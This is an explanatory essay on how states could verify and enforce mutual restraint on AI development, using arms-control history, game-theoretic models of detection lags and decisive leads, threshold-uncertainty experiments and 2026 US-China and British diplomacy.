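# Mutual Restraint on AI Development When Violations Cannot Be Observed or Dated

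## The problem of violations with no visible moment

A restraint agreement is a mutual promise by states, legally binding or not, not to build, test or develop something. States have made such promises about nuclear missiles, poison gas and germ weapons. Researchers and some politicians now want one for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep anyone from building systems that people could not control or that would give one country overwhelming power. Every such agreement has a threshold, the line the parties promise not to cross. Most also need verification, a way for one party to gain justified confidence that another is keeping its promise.

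Verification was comparatively easy for missile silos. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new silos for long-range land-based missiles after 1 July. A silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes months and heavy machinery to dig, and the hole shows up in satellite photographs. An analyst who counts silos in June and again in September can tell whether the other side has dug a new one and roughly when. The rule still led to a dispute in 1973, when American analysts spotted shafts of an odd design and Soviet officials said they were launch-control posts. The shafts stayed in place while the two sides argued, and later intelligence confirmed the Soviet explanation.

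An analyst checking a promise not to develop a dangerous AI system has much less to count. Developers train such a system by running a program over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips until it acquires the abilities they want. The chips are dual-use, so the same ones can train a permitted translation model one month and a forbidden model the next. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. The finished system is a file that an engineer can copy onto a few drives. Even its developers often learn what it can do only by testing it.

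### Ambiguous lines, gradual approaches and late discoveries

Suppose two governments promise not to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. One of them then builds a model that outdoes every mathematician and programmer but runs a company worse than an average manager. Its officials say the model is permitted, and the rival's officials say it is forbidden. The two sides agree on every fact about the model but have no unambiguous line for what counts as superintelligence, so more surveillance would not settle the dispute.

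A line can also be clear in principle but crossed on no particular day. The obvious case is handing AI research over to AI. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had just received a letter on the subject from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the letter that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Under a promise to keep humans in charge of AI research, a laboratory could hand a little more of the work to its agents every month. A rival that protested in any given month would be objecting to a step hardly bigger than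 the one it had let pass the month before.

Other violations would be obvious to anyone who saw them, but outsiders don't discover them until much later. Outsiders grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only years after Moscow had promised not to have one. Similarly, a state might train a forbidden AI model in a facility that its rival believes is a weather-forecasting centre. If the rival learns of this from a defector two years later, the chips may be running weather forecasts again and the logs may be gone.

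Clearer drafting can fix ambiguity, but it doesn't help anyone find a hidden building. Regular measurement helps detect a gradual approach to a limit only if the parties have agreed what to measure. A real case would probably combine all of these problems. For example, a defector might describe a project that began three years earlier, grew in small steps, and may or may not have crossed a vaguely worded limit.

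### Why restraint rests on a later response

No police force makes great powers keep their promises, so their restraint usually depends on the expectation that cheating now will hurt them later. Game theorists study this with a model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two rivals each decide, every year, whether to hold back or build. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build, they race, and each gets 1. If only one builds, the builder gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but their order creates the dilemma. In a single year, building is better whatever the rival does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

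Repeating the choice every year can remove the incentive to cheat. This happens if each side holds back for as long as its rival does, but builds every year from then on if it ever catches the rival building. Over five years, mutual restraint brings each side 15. A side that cheats in the first year, and whose rival responds from the second, gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each of the next four, for a total of 9.

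The result depends on how much each side cares about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's benefit compared with this year's. If the game has no fixed end, restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating whenever δ is one half or more. A government that expects to lose office soon, or that thinks the contest will be over in a year, may have a δ below one half.

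All of this assumes that each side sees what the other did last year. The steps in the reasoning do not all depend on the same information.

| Step in the reasoning | Must the rival see the violation? | Must the rival know its date? |
|---|---|---|
| A cheater gains while the other side holds back | No | No |
| The other side stops holding back | Yes | No |
| The response comes early enough to outweigh the gain | Yes, and soon | No |
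| The response fits the size of the offence | Yes | Yes, to judge how large a head start the cheater has |
| Both sides can tell an offence from a retaliation | Yes | Yes, to know who moved first |
| The response stops when the cheating stops | Yes | Yes, to know whether the cheating is over |

People tend to forget the right-hand column. Suppose two rivals each discover in 2031 that the other has at some point trained a forbidden model. Whichever did so first broke the promise, and the other may only have been responding. Without dates, both will claim to have been second. If one of the models was trained before the agreement took effect, it was not a violation. Forbidden work that began five years ago also calls for a different response from work that began last month, because the head start may be far larger. A rule as blunt as "build forever once the rival is caught" needs little of this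 information, but any milder rule, under which the parties punish an offence and then resume cooperating, needs the dates.

Deterrence depends on whether a government expects to be caught cheating. A government that overestimates its rival's spies may comply even when nobody is watching, and one that knows of a blind spot may cheat despite an expensive monitoring system.

Four terms describe how far a real agreement falls short of the textbook game. The detection probability is the chance that a violation is noticed in a given period. If it is 30 percent a year and the years are independent, a hidden project has about a one in three chance of going unnoticed for three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

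The detection lag is the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side. In the five-year example, restraint yields a total of 15. A cheater ends up with 9 if discovered after one year, 13 after two, and 17 after three. With a three-year lag, cheating therefore yields more than restraint, even though the rival discovers it and responds. The lag could matter more with AI than in this example. If the hidden work produces a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other side can no longer respond to it, the cheater avoids punishment altogether.

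A missed violation is a real violation that the other side fails to notice. A false alarm is evidence that points to a violation where there was none. With any given set of instruments, analysts can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If they watch 200 data centres and each has a 1 percent chance a year of producing a false alarm, they should expect two false alarms a year, and under the unforgiving rule a single one ends the agreement. If they require stronger evidence before reporting a violation, false alarms become rarer, but a careful cheater can do more without being caught.

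The United States and China have already had a similar dispute. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of leading American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the charge groundless. No restraint agreement was at stake, so the dispute went no further. If an agreement had been in force, and an accusation could have triggered a response under it, both governments and outside observers would have had to decide whether this was a violation or a false alarm.

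### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

None of the AI arrangements that the United States and China reached in 2026 limits what either country may develop, and neither does the agreement Britain is proposing.

The two powers had one earlier understanding to build on. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). That agreement restricts how AI is used but doesn't limit what AI either country can build.

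In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the replacement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not systems far beyond human ability.

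The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, and it bears on violations only indirectly. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. A state that is hiding a project will not report it on such a line, so the channel would help a future restraint agreement by clearing up false alarms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts and set procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, even if they did not yet trust each other. Such lines have not always worked, though. In 1999, after American planes accidentally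 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

The governments planned a further exchange for November. Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. The outcome of the exchange is known mainly through the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and it is unclear whether officials also met separately. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xi called for the two countries to prevent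 AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language account by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result is a statement on military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview the next day. In a sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which are different promises. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has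 explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because a missile flies the same way whether an officer or a program chose its target. An officer who approves ten targets an hour this year may also be approving a thousand an hour in three years, without anyone having decided to remove the human. Like the nuclear understanding, this one covers the use of AI, not its development.

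In the US-China relationship, AI development is slowed by restrictions that one side imposes on the other. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. An export control does not depend on a promise from the state it targets, and this one does not require the United States to restrain its own AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

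Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
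- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these caps the size or ability of a model. The first would come close if read literally, because the AI Security Institute told Burnham in its letter that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Today's most advanced models would therefore already fail the test. Burnham presumably does not mean that, and the test's intended meaning will depend on the international standards that the institute has promised to publish before the Miami summit.

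The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join. Trump had rejected global regulation less than two weeks before Burnham announced the plan. So far, only researchers have drafted texts that would limit AI development, including an agreement to prevent superintelligence.

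## Working out whether secret violation would pay

A government tempted to break a restraint agreement in secret has to estimate what the forbidden work would cost, how likely it is to succeed, how likely the rival is to notice, and how much it would lose if the rival did. Coe and Vaynman (2019) combine these in one inequality in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start by asking why rivals seldom avoid the expense of an arms race. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could in principle save money by working out how the race would end and settling on those terms.

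### A model of an arms control deal

In the model, states A and B are in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. B could build a new weapon, and A can watch for signs of it. Time passes in short periods, and each one runs as follows:

1. A either takes some costly action against B (a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own), which ends the game, or offers B a share of what they are disputing.
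2. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it chooses in secret whether to spend money on the weapon. An attempt succeeds with a fixed probability.
4. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know immediately. If it fails, A may or may not learn that B tried.

Without a deal, B builds whenever it gets the chance, and A either puts up with this or responds with an arms race or a war. Under a deal, B promises not to build and A rewards B with better offers. If A catches B building, A permanently stops making the better offers and both sides behave as if they had never made a deal. A can't credibly threaten anything worse, because carrying out the threat would not be in A's interest.

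Coe and Vaynman first consider a deal without inspections, in which A relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. They prove that such a deal is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of next period's benefits compared with this period's | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | 0.1 |
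| τ | Detection probability: the chance that A notices an attempt that failed | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus: what the two sides together save by having a deal | 4 |
| k | What one period of secret work costs B | 0.05 |
| W | What B's position is worth once it is newly armed | 9 |
| V | What B's position is worth if A punishes it | 1 |

In this example, which uses invented values, a period is a quarter of a year and the disputed thing yields one unit of benefit a quarter. With δ at 0.95, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. Suppose an arms race would leave A with 15 of these units and B with 1, and would destroy the other 4. Those 4 units are the surplus. A can give all of them to B and be no worse off than in the race, so the most generous deal is worth 5 units to B.

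The right side of the inequality is B's temptation, the net gain B expects from one quarter of secret work. That work lowers B's payoff by 0.05 and has a one in ten chance of raising it from 1 to 9 a quarter later. With the delayed gain discounted by a factor of 0.95, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.71. The left side is what B expects to lose. B loses the reward, worth 4, if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if it fails and A notices. The combined chance is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.19 × 4 = 0.722. This slightly exceeds the temptation, so the deal holds even though A misses nine out of ten failed attempts.

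The model includes missed violations but no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their results, although a high rate makes deals harder to sustain because A may punish a state that has complied.

In an agreement on AI, both sides could cheat, and the same surplus has to deter both. Coe and Vaynman work out this case in an online appendix. Each side needs a share of S big enough to outweigh its temptation to cheat, and no deal is possible if the two required shares add up to more than S. With the example's numbers on both sides, the required detection probability rises from about 0.10 to about 0.30 a quarter.

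### If success stays hidden

The example holds only because a cheater's success reveals the cheating. Coe and Vaynman justify this by pointing out that a newly armed state has a strong incentive to reveal its new power so that it can extract concessions. The argument fits nuclear weapons well but AI less well, because an AI system can be very useful without being announced. A government whose model finds flaws in foreign software or speeds up its weapons research gains most by keeping the model secret.

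Without this assumption, the deal can fail. The following example is an illustration, not one of Coe and Vaynman's results. Suppose that A notices a successful attempt no more often than a failed one, and that a hidden weapon is worth as much to B as one it displays. B now loses its reward only if A notices, so the term λ + τ(1 − λ) shrinks to τ. The left side falls from 0.722 to 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.38. The temptation is still 0.71, so the deal fails. To restore it, A would have to raise its detection probability to about 0.19 a quarter.

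The variant is somewhat generous to the cheater. A system built mainly to intimidate would be worth less while it stayed secret, because rivals won't make concessions over a weapon they don't know exists. A system used for espionage or research could be worth nearly as much in secret as it would be if others knew about it.

A larger gain also requires a higher probability of detection. If W − V rises from 8 to 15, the temptation rises to 1.375. The detection probability must then reach about 29 percent a quarter if success is visible and 36 percent if it is hidden, or roughly 75 and 83 percent a year. The table adds two cases in which the secret work goes faster.

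| Chance of success per quarter (λ) | Gain from success (W − V) | τ needed if success is visible | τ needed if success is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the deal survives only if A detects almost every violation. λ can be that high because B builds quickly or because A responds slowly. Coe and Vaynman choose short periods so that A can react before B has got far, which keeps λ small. But if A needs a year to confirm its suspicions and restart its own programme, λ should be the chance that B succeeds within a year.

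Coe and Vaynman also identify three things that should make a deal harder to reach without inspections. Dual-use technology lowers τ. A state that is already good at the technology has a higher λ. A total ban is harder to uphold than a cap, because one secret warhead matters much more between states that have none than between states that have a hundred each. A ban on superintelligence faces all three problems, because the chips are dual-use, the most likely cheaters are the world's most capable developers, and the ban is total.

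Inspections would raise τ. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, for instance, B would gain nothing by cheating that it could not have gained without a deal, since A would see the work start and respond just as it would have with no deal in place. In practice, inspectors also see things that would help their side in a war, and Coe and Vaynman blame this for the failure of arms control in cases from the 1920s to Iraq.

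### When discovery comes late

In the model, A's signal about last quarter's work arrives this quarter or never. In practice, violations are often discovered years later, and a later penalty deters less. At a discount of 5 percent a quarter, a penalty two years away carries 66 percent of its full weight (0.95 to the eighth power), and one ten years away carries 13 percent.

In the variant with hidden success and a gain of 8, a two-year lag raises the detection probability A needs to deter cheating from 0.19 to about 0.28. With a ten-year lag, even certain detection would not be enough, because the expected loss, discounted to today, would be only about 0.49, less than the temptation of 0.71. These figures cover a single quarter of cheating. A state that expects to go undetected for two years can try eight times, and at λ = 0.1 it has a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

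The repeated prisoner's dilemma is more encouraging. Its yearly payoffs are 3 for restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 for racing. If the rival always discovers cheating, but only after n years, the cheater gets 5 a year for n years and 1 a year after that. If the game has no fixed end, restraint is at least as good as cheating when δⁿ is at least one half, where δ is now the yearly weight.

| Years before the rival responds | Yearly δ needed for restraint |
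|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A discount rate of 5 percent a quarter gives a yearly discount factor, δ, of about 0.81. A government that discounts at this rate would not cheat if discovery took three years, but would if it took five.

Economists have proved much more general versions of this. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, shows that cooperation can survive any fixed, finite delay if the players are patient enough. In a three-player example, the δ that cooperation requires rises from 1/3 to 0.414 when two of the players see each other's moves one period late. In that game it never rises above one half, however long the delays, as long as every player has at least one other who sees its moves immediately. That observer can stop cooperating at once and cut the cheater's gains before the others find out, but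 two superpowers watching only each other have no such third player.

Fixed delays are still unrealistic, since nobody knows in advance how long it will take to detect a defector. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) allows the delay to vary at random and lets each player learn things without the other knowing what it has learned. A government that retaliates as soon as it receives evidence may then look like the aggressor to a rival that doesn't know the evidence exists. The paper's solution is to have every player wait before responding to what it has learned.

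Suppose that every violation is discovered within two years. The governments split their relationship into three threads: years 1, 4, 7 and so on; years 2, 5, 8 and so on; and years 3, 6, 9 and so on. In year 4, each government looks only at what happened in year 1 and ignores anything it has heard about years 2 and 3. Both have the full facts about year 1 by then, so there is no lag within a thread. But moves in a thread are three years apart instead of one, so δ³ replaces δ. Restraint in the prisoner's dilemma above therefore needs a δ of about 0.79, the same figure as in the table.

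Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this works in general when the lag has an upper limit. Players can sustain any outcome with the lag that sufficiently patient players could sustain with immediate information, if they are more patient still. Two other theorems cover lags of any length and a small chance that the evidence never arrives. One applies to two players whose evidence is almost perfectly accurate when it arrives. The other allows any number of players and noisier evidence, but the players must be able to exchange messages quickly, and they stop cooperating permanently if their reports contradict each other.

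The theorems rest on assumptions that may not hold for a hidden AI project. They assume that each piece of evidence carries a timestamp, so a player knows which period it concerns. A defector's account of a secret laboratory may carry no reliable date, in which case a government wouldn't know which thread the offence belongs to. The theorems also require the chance that evidence never arrives to be small, but a well-run project might stay secret for good. Finally, they assume that delays are random and independent of the players' actions, whereas a real cheater would spend money to lengthen them.

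Longer delays are not always harmful. In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) study a firm whose customers learn about the quality of its goods late and imperfectly. Even an honest firm sometimes makes a bad product, so customers sometimes punish it unfairly. When news is delayed, one threatened punishment can keep the firm honest over several periods, so fewer unfair punishments are needed. Delay therefore helps a patient firm, but unpredictable delay helps it less than a steady delay of the same average length. This is a reason for an arms agreement to prefer a dependable annual inspection report to tips that arrive at random. It is not a reason to welcome delay itself, because customers can still punish a firm that has cheated them for a year, whereas a party that has secretly violated an AI agreement for that long might be too powerful to punish.

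### When the violation wins the contest

All the results on lags assume that the same game continues after the violation, so the victim can always respond later. A decisive lead breaks that assumption. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which only works if the others will have later chances to respond.

Patience is then no longer enough to prevent cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a hidden programme has a probability q of producing a decisive lead before the rival finds out. If it does, the cheater gets 5 a year forever. If the rival finds out first, both sides race and get 1 a year. A very patient government compares 3 a year from restraint with an average of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from cheating. It cheats if q is above one half, and more patience would not change this,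 because the gain from a decisive lead lasts as long as the loss from being found out. If dominance is worth 9 a year instead of 5, it cheats whenever q is above one quarter.

The inequality from the arms control model changes in a similar way. If A can't withdraw the reward once B has succeeded, B is deterred only by the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and the left side becomes δτ(1 − λ)S. With slow secret work (λ = 0.1) and a gain of 8, the deal still holds at a detection probability of about 0.21. With fast work (λ = 0.5), it fails even if A detects every failed attempt, because half of all attempts succeed before A can punish them.

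Whether cheating is worthwhile therefore depends on the chance of catching the cheater in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause this way. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their systems. If the follower secretly continues, it needs twelve months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped provides less and less to copy. If the leader discovers the violation within those twelve months (the response window), it restarts and the two countries race, but a later discovery does not change the outcome.

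In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't answer, 1.0 from a race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. A secret advance stops being better than cooperating once the chance of discovery within the window reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. Monitors who made one finding every 31 months on average would meet that threshold.

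A 32 percent chance of discovery is a surprisingly low requirement, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. The agreement would rely entirely on both governments correctly working out that cheating doesn't pay, and a leader who overestimated the gain or underestimated the monitors might well try it. The figure also depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They include the risk that AI development ends in catastrophe, which is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do, so the cheater endangers itself as well. If control over the future were ten times as valuable as Gan assumes, with everything else the same, the required chance of discovery would be about 66 percent.

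The window also shrinks during the pause because chip stocks keep growing, so a breakout that begins later goes faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. By then, deterrence takes about twice as much monitoring as it did at the start. Monitoring costs money in the model, and just before month 19 in the main example, the countries begin to prefer racing to paying for it. If restarting takes the leader two months, this happens before month 11.

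Rivals that are closer together have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The United States and China would want to know which case applies to them before signing an agreement, and they may disagree about which one does.

The leader must also want to punish a violation by resuming the race. In the main example it does, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower win than race, and no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

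Researchers disagree about whether an AI lead could be decisive at all. Patell and Guest call a lead decisive only if it lets a country get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, since the country would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory attack, including a nuclear one, to a level it could accept. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for instance because the follower can use it to cripple the leader's programme.

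Deterrence may depend more on whether governments believe secret violation would pay than on whether it actually would. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world will not be deterred by a penalty due in five years. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this belief also affects who joins. If a large lead brings lasting dominance, the country that is ahead has little reason to accept even mutual monitoring. Daley adds that a system which finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning".

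Besides improving monitoring, countries can choose terms that reduce how much the first cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that stops both sides just short of a decisive system does badly by this measure, because a cheater could complete the system with a few months of secret work. One that stops them much earlier leaves the cheater with much more work to do. Gan's results for two equally advanced countries show how much the size of the lead needed to win matters. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible even at the start. If it takes a twelve-month lead, an agreement can last about a year, and if it takes eighteen months, nearly two years.

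## Choosing a line that both sides can recognise

Governments that want to stop well short of dangerous AI have to decide where the danger begins, which nobody knows exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They had 500 students in Germany play a game in which each group could prevent a disaster only if its members contributed enough in total.

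### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

The students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1.00. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, or 15 per player, so the group could reach it only by buying some of the expensive chips. The players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own, then decided what to contribute.

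One hundred of the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150. The others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed.

An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is narrow enough. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The chip costs €1.00 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95, so buying it pays only if 15/R is at least 0.95, which means R can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg write this threshold as φ = X/(c − b), where X is the loss from disaster, c the price of an expensive chip and b its return to each player. Another chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer when the range is 10, but only €0.75 when the range is 20. The wider range makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because the chip is then worth less to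 its buyer than its net cost, although the ten players together would gain about €8 from it.

| Threshold | Average pot | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| 145–155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 groups were sure to avoid it, and 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | 117 | 55% | No group avoided it |
| 135–165 | 113 | 46% | No group avoided it |
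| 100–200 | 77 | 18% | 9 groups had no chance, and 1 had a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory predicts the dividing line. The best group in the third row collected 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Pledges did not predict the collapse. The average pledge stayed between 14.7 and 15.8 chips in all five versions and was highest in the version where players gave least.

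These students at least knew the odds. In a related experiment published in 2015, Astrid Dannenberg and four colleagues sometimes withheld the odds too, and cooperation was lowest when they did. Governments thinking about AI don't know the odds either, because experts don't agree on how likely the danger is to begin at any given point.

One hope is that warning signs will narrow the range of possible thresholds in time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute, and lost 90 percent of any remaining money if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided disaster 90 percent of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent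 chance on average. Halfway through, some other groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 didn't help (38 percent), while narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, although with ten groups per version the improvement could be luck.

Even with the better warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe. The average group contributed $124. Players mostly aimed for the middle of the range, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If scientists gave governments a range for the point at which AI becomes dangerous, governments might also aim for the middle.

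The parallel with AI has limits. In both experiments, nature imposes the penalty automatically, it hurts everyone, and everyone knows its size. AI would resemble the game if all governments were sure that a certain kind of system would escape control and kill people everywhere. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to bring it victory does not see crossing the line as a loss, so for that government there may be no X.

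Players in these games also see what the others gave, so the experiments can't show how a vague line affects hidden violations. They do show that vagueness can destroy cooperation even when nobody can cheat in secret and everyone wants to avoid the same disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty is large, countries have to punish one another instead of relying on nature to do it. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions. Similarly, the parties to an AI agreement can set a definite line, with a penalty for crossing it, without knowing the true danger point. The line has to be easy to recognise and close enough to the danger to be worth enforcing. Each of the main candidates meets one of these requirements better than the other.

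| Basis of the line | What the parties would ban | When a developer crosses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work with no peaceful justification | When the aim changes | The same work can serve a permitted aim |
| Capability | Models that can do certain dangerous things | At some point between two tests | The model must exist before anyone can test it |
| Training compute | Training runs above a set number of operations | When the running total passes the number | The number stands for less danger or more as methods change |
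| Research activity | Certain kinds of AI research | When the work starts, often on a small scale | Much of it looks like permitted research |

### Bans that depend on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose.

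This kind of wording continues to apply as technology changes. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers organisms that nobody could have engineered at the time. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered the Novichok nerve agents for decades before its members added them to its lists of named chemicals in 2019.

When a rule depends on purpose, the parties can know all the facts and still disagree about whether someone has broken it. In the late 1990s the CIA had contractors build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread its contents. Officials called the work defensive, but some government lawyers thought the Biological Weapons Convention forbade it. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces such disputes by adding numerical limits. For instance, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, whatever it says they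 are for. The chemical convention also has inspectors, which the biological convention lacks.

A purpose test would work less well for AI than for biological agents. Several tonnes of anthrax have no plausible civilian use, so the quantity is evidence of intent. A company that trains a very large general-purpose model can truthfully say that it wants to sell office software and cure diseases, and the model may still be dangerous. A ban based on purpose would also miss a developer who built a superintelligence by accident.

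### Bans that depend on what a model can do

A capability line addresses the danger directly. The parties could ban any model that can design a new pathogen, break into well-defended networks or do AI research without human help. But even a model's developers sometimes cannot tell whether it can do these things.

Leading AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, and report the results in documents called system cards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against misuse for biological and similar weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the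 company's definition.

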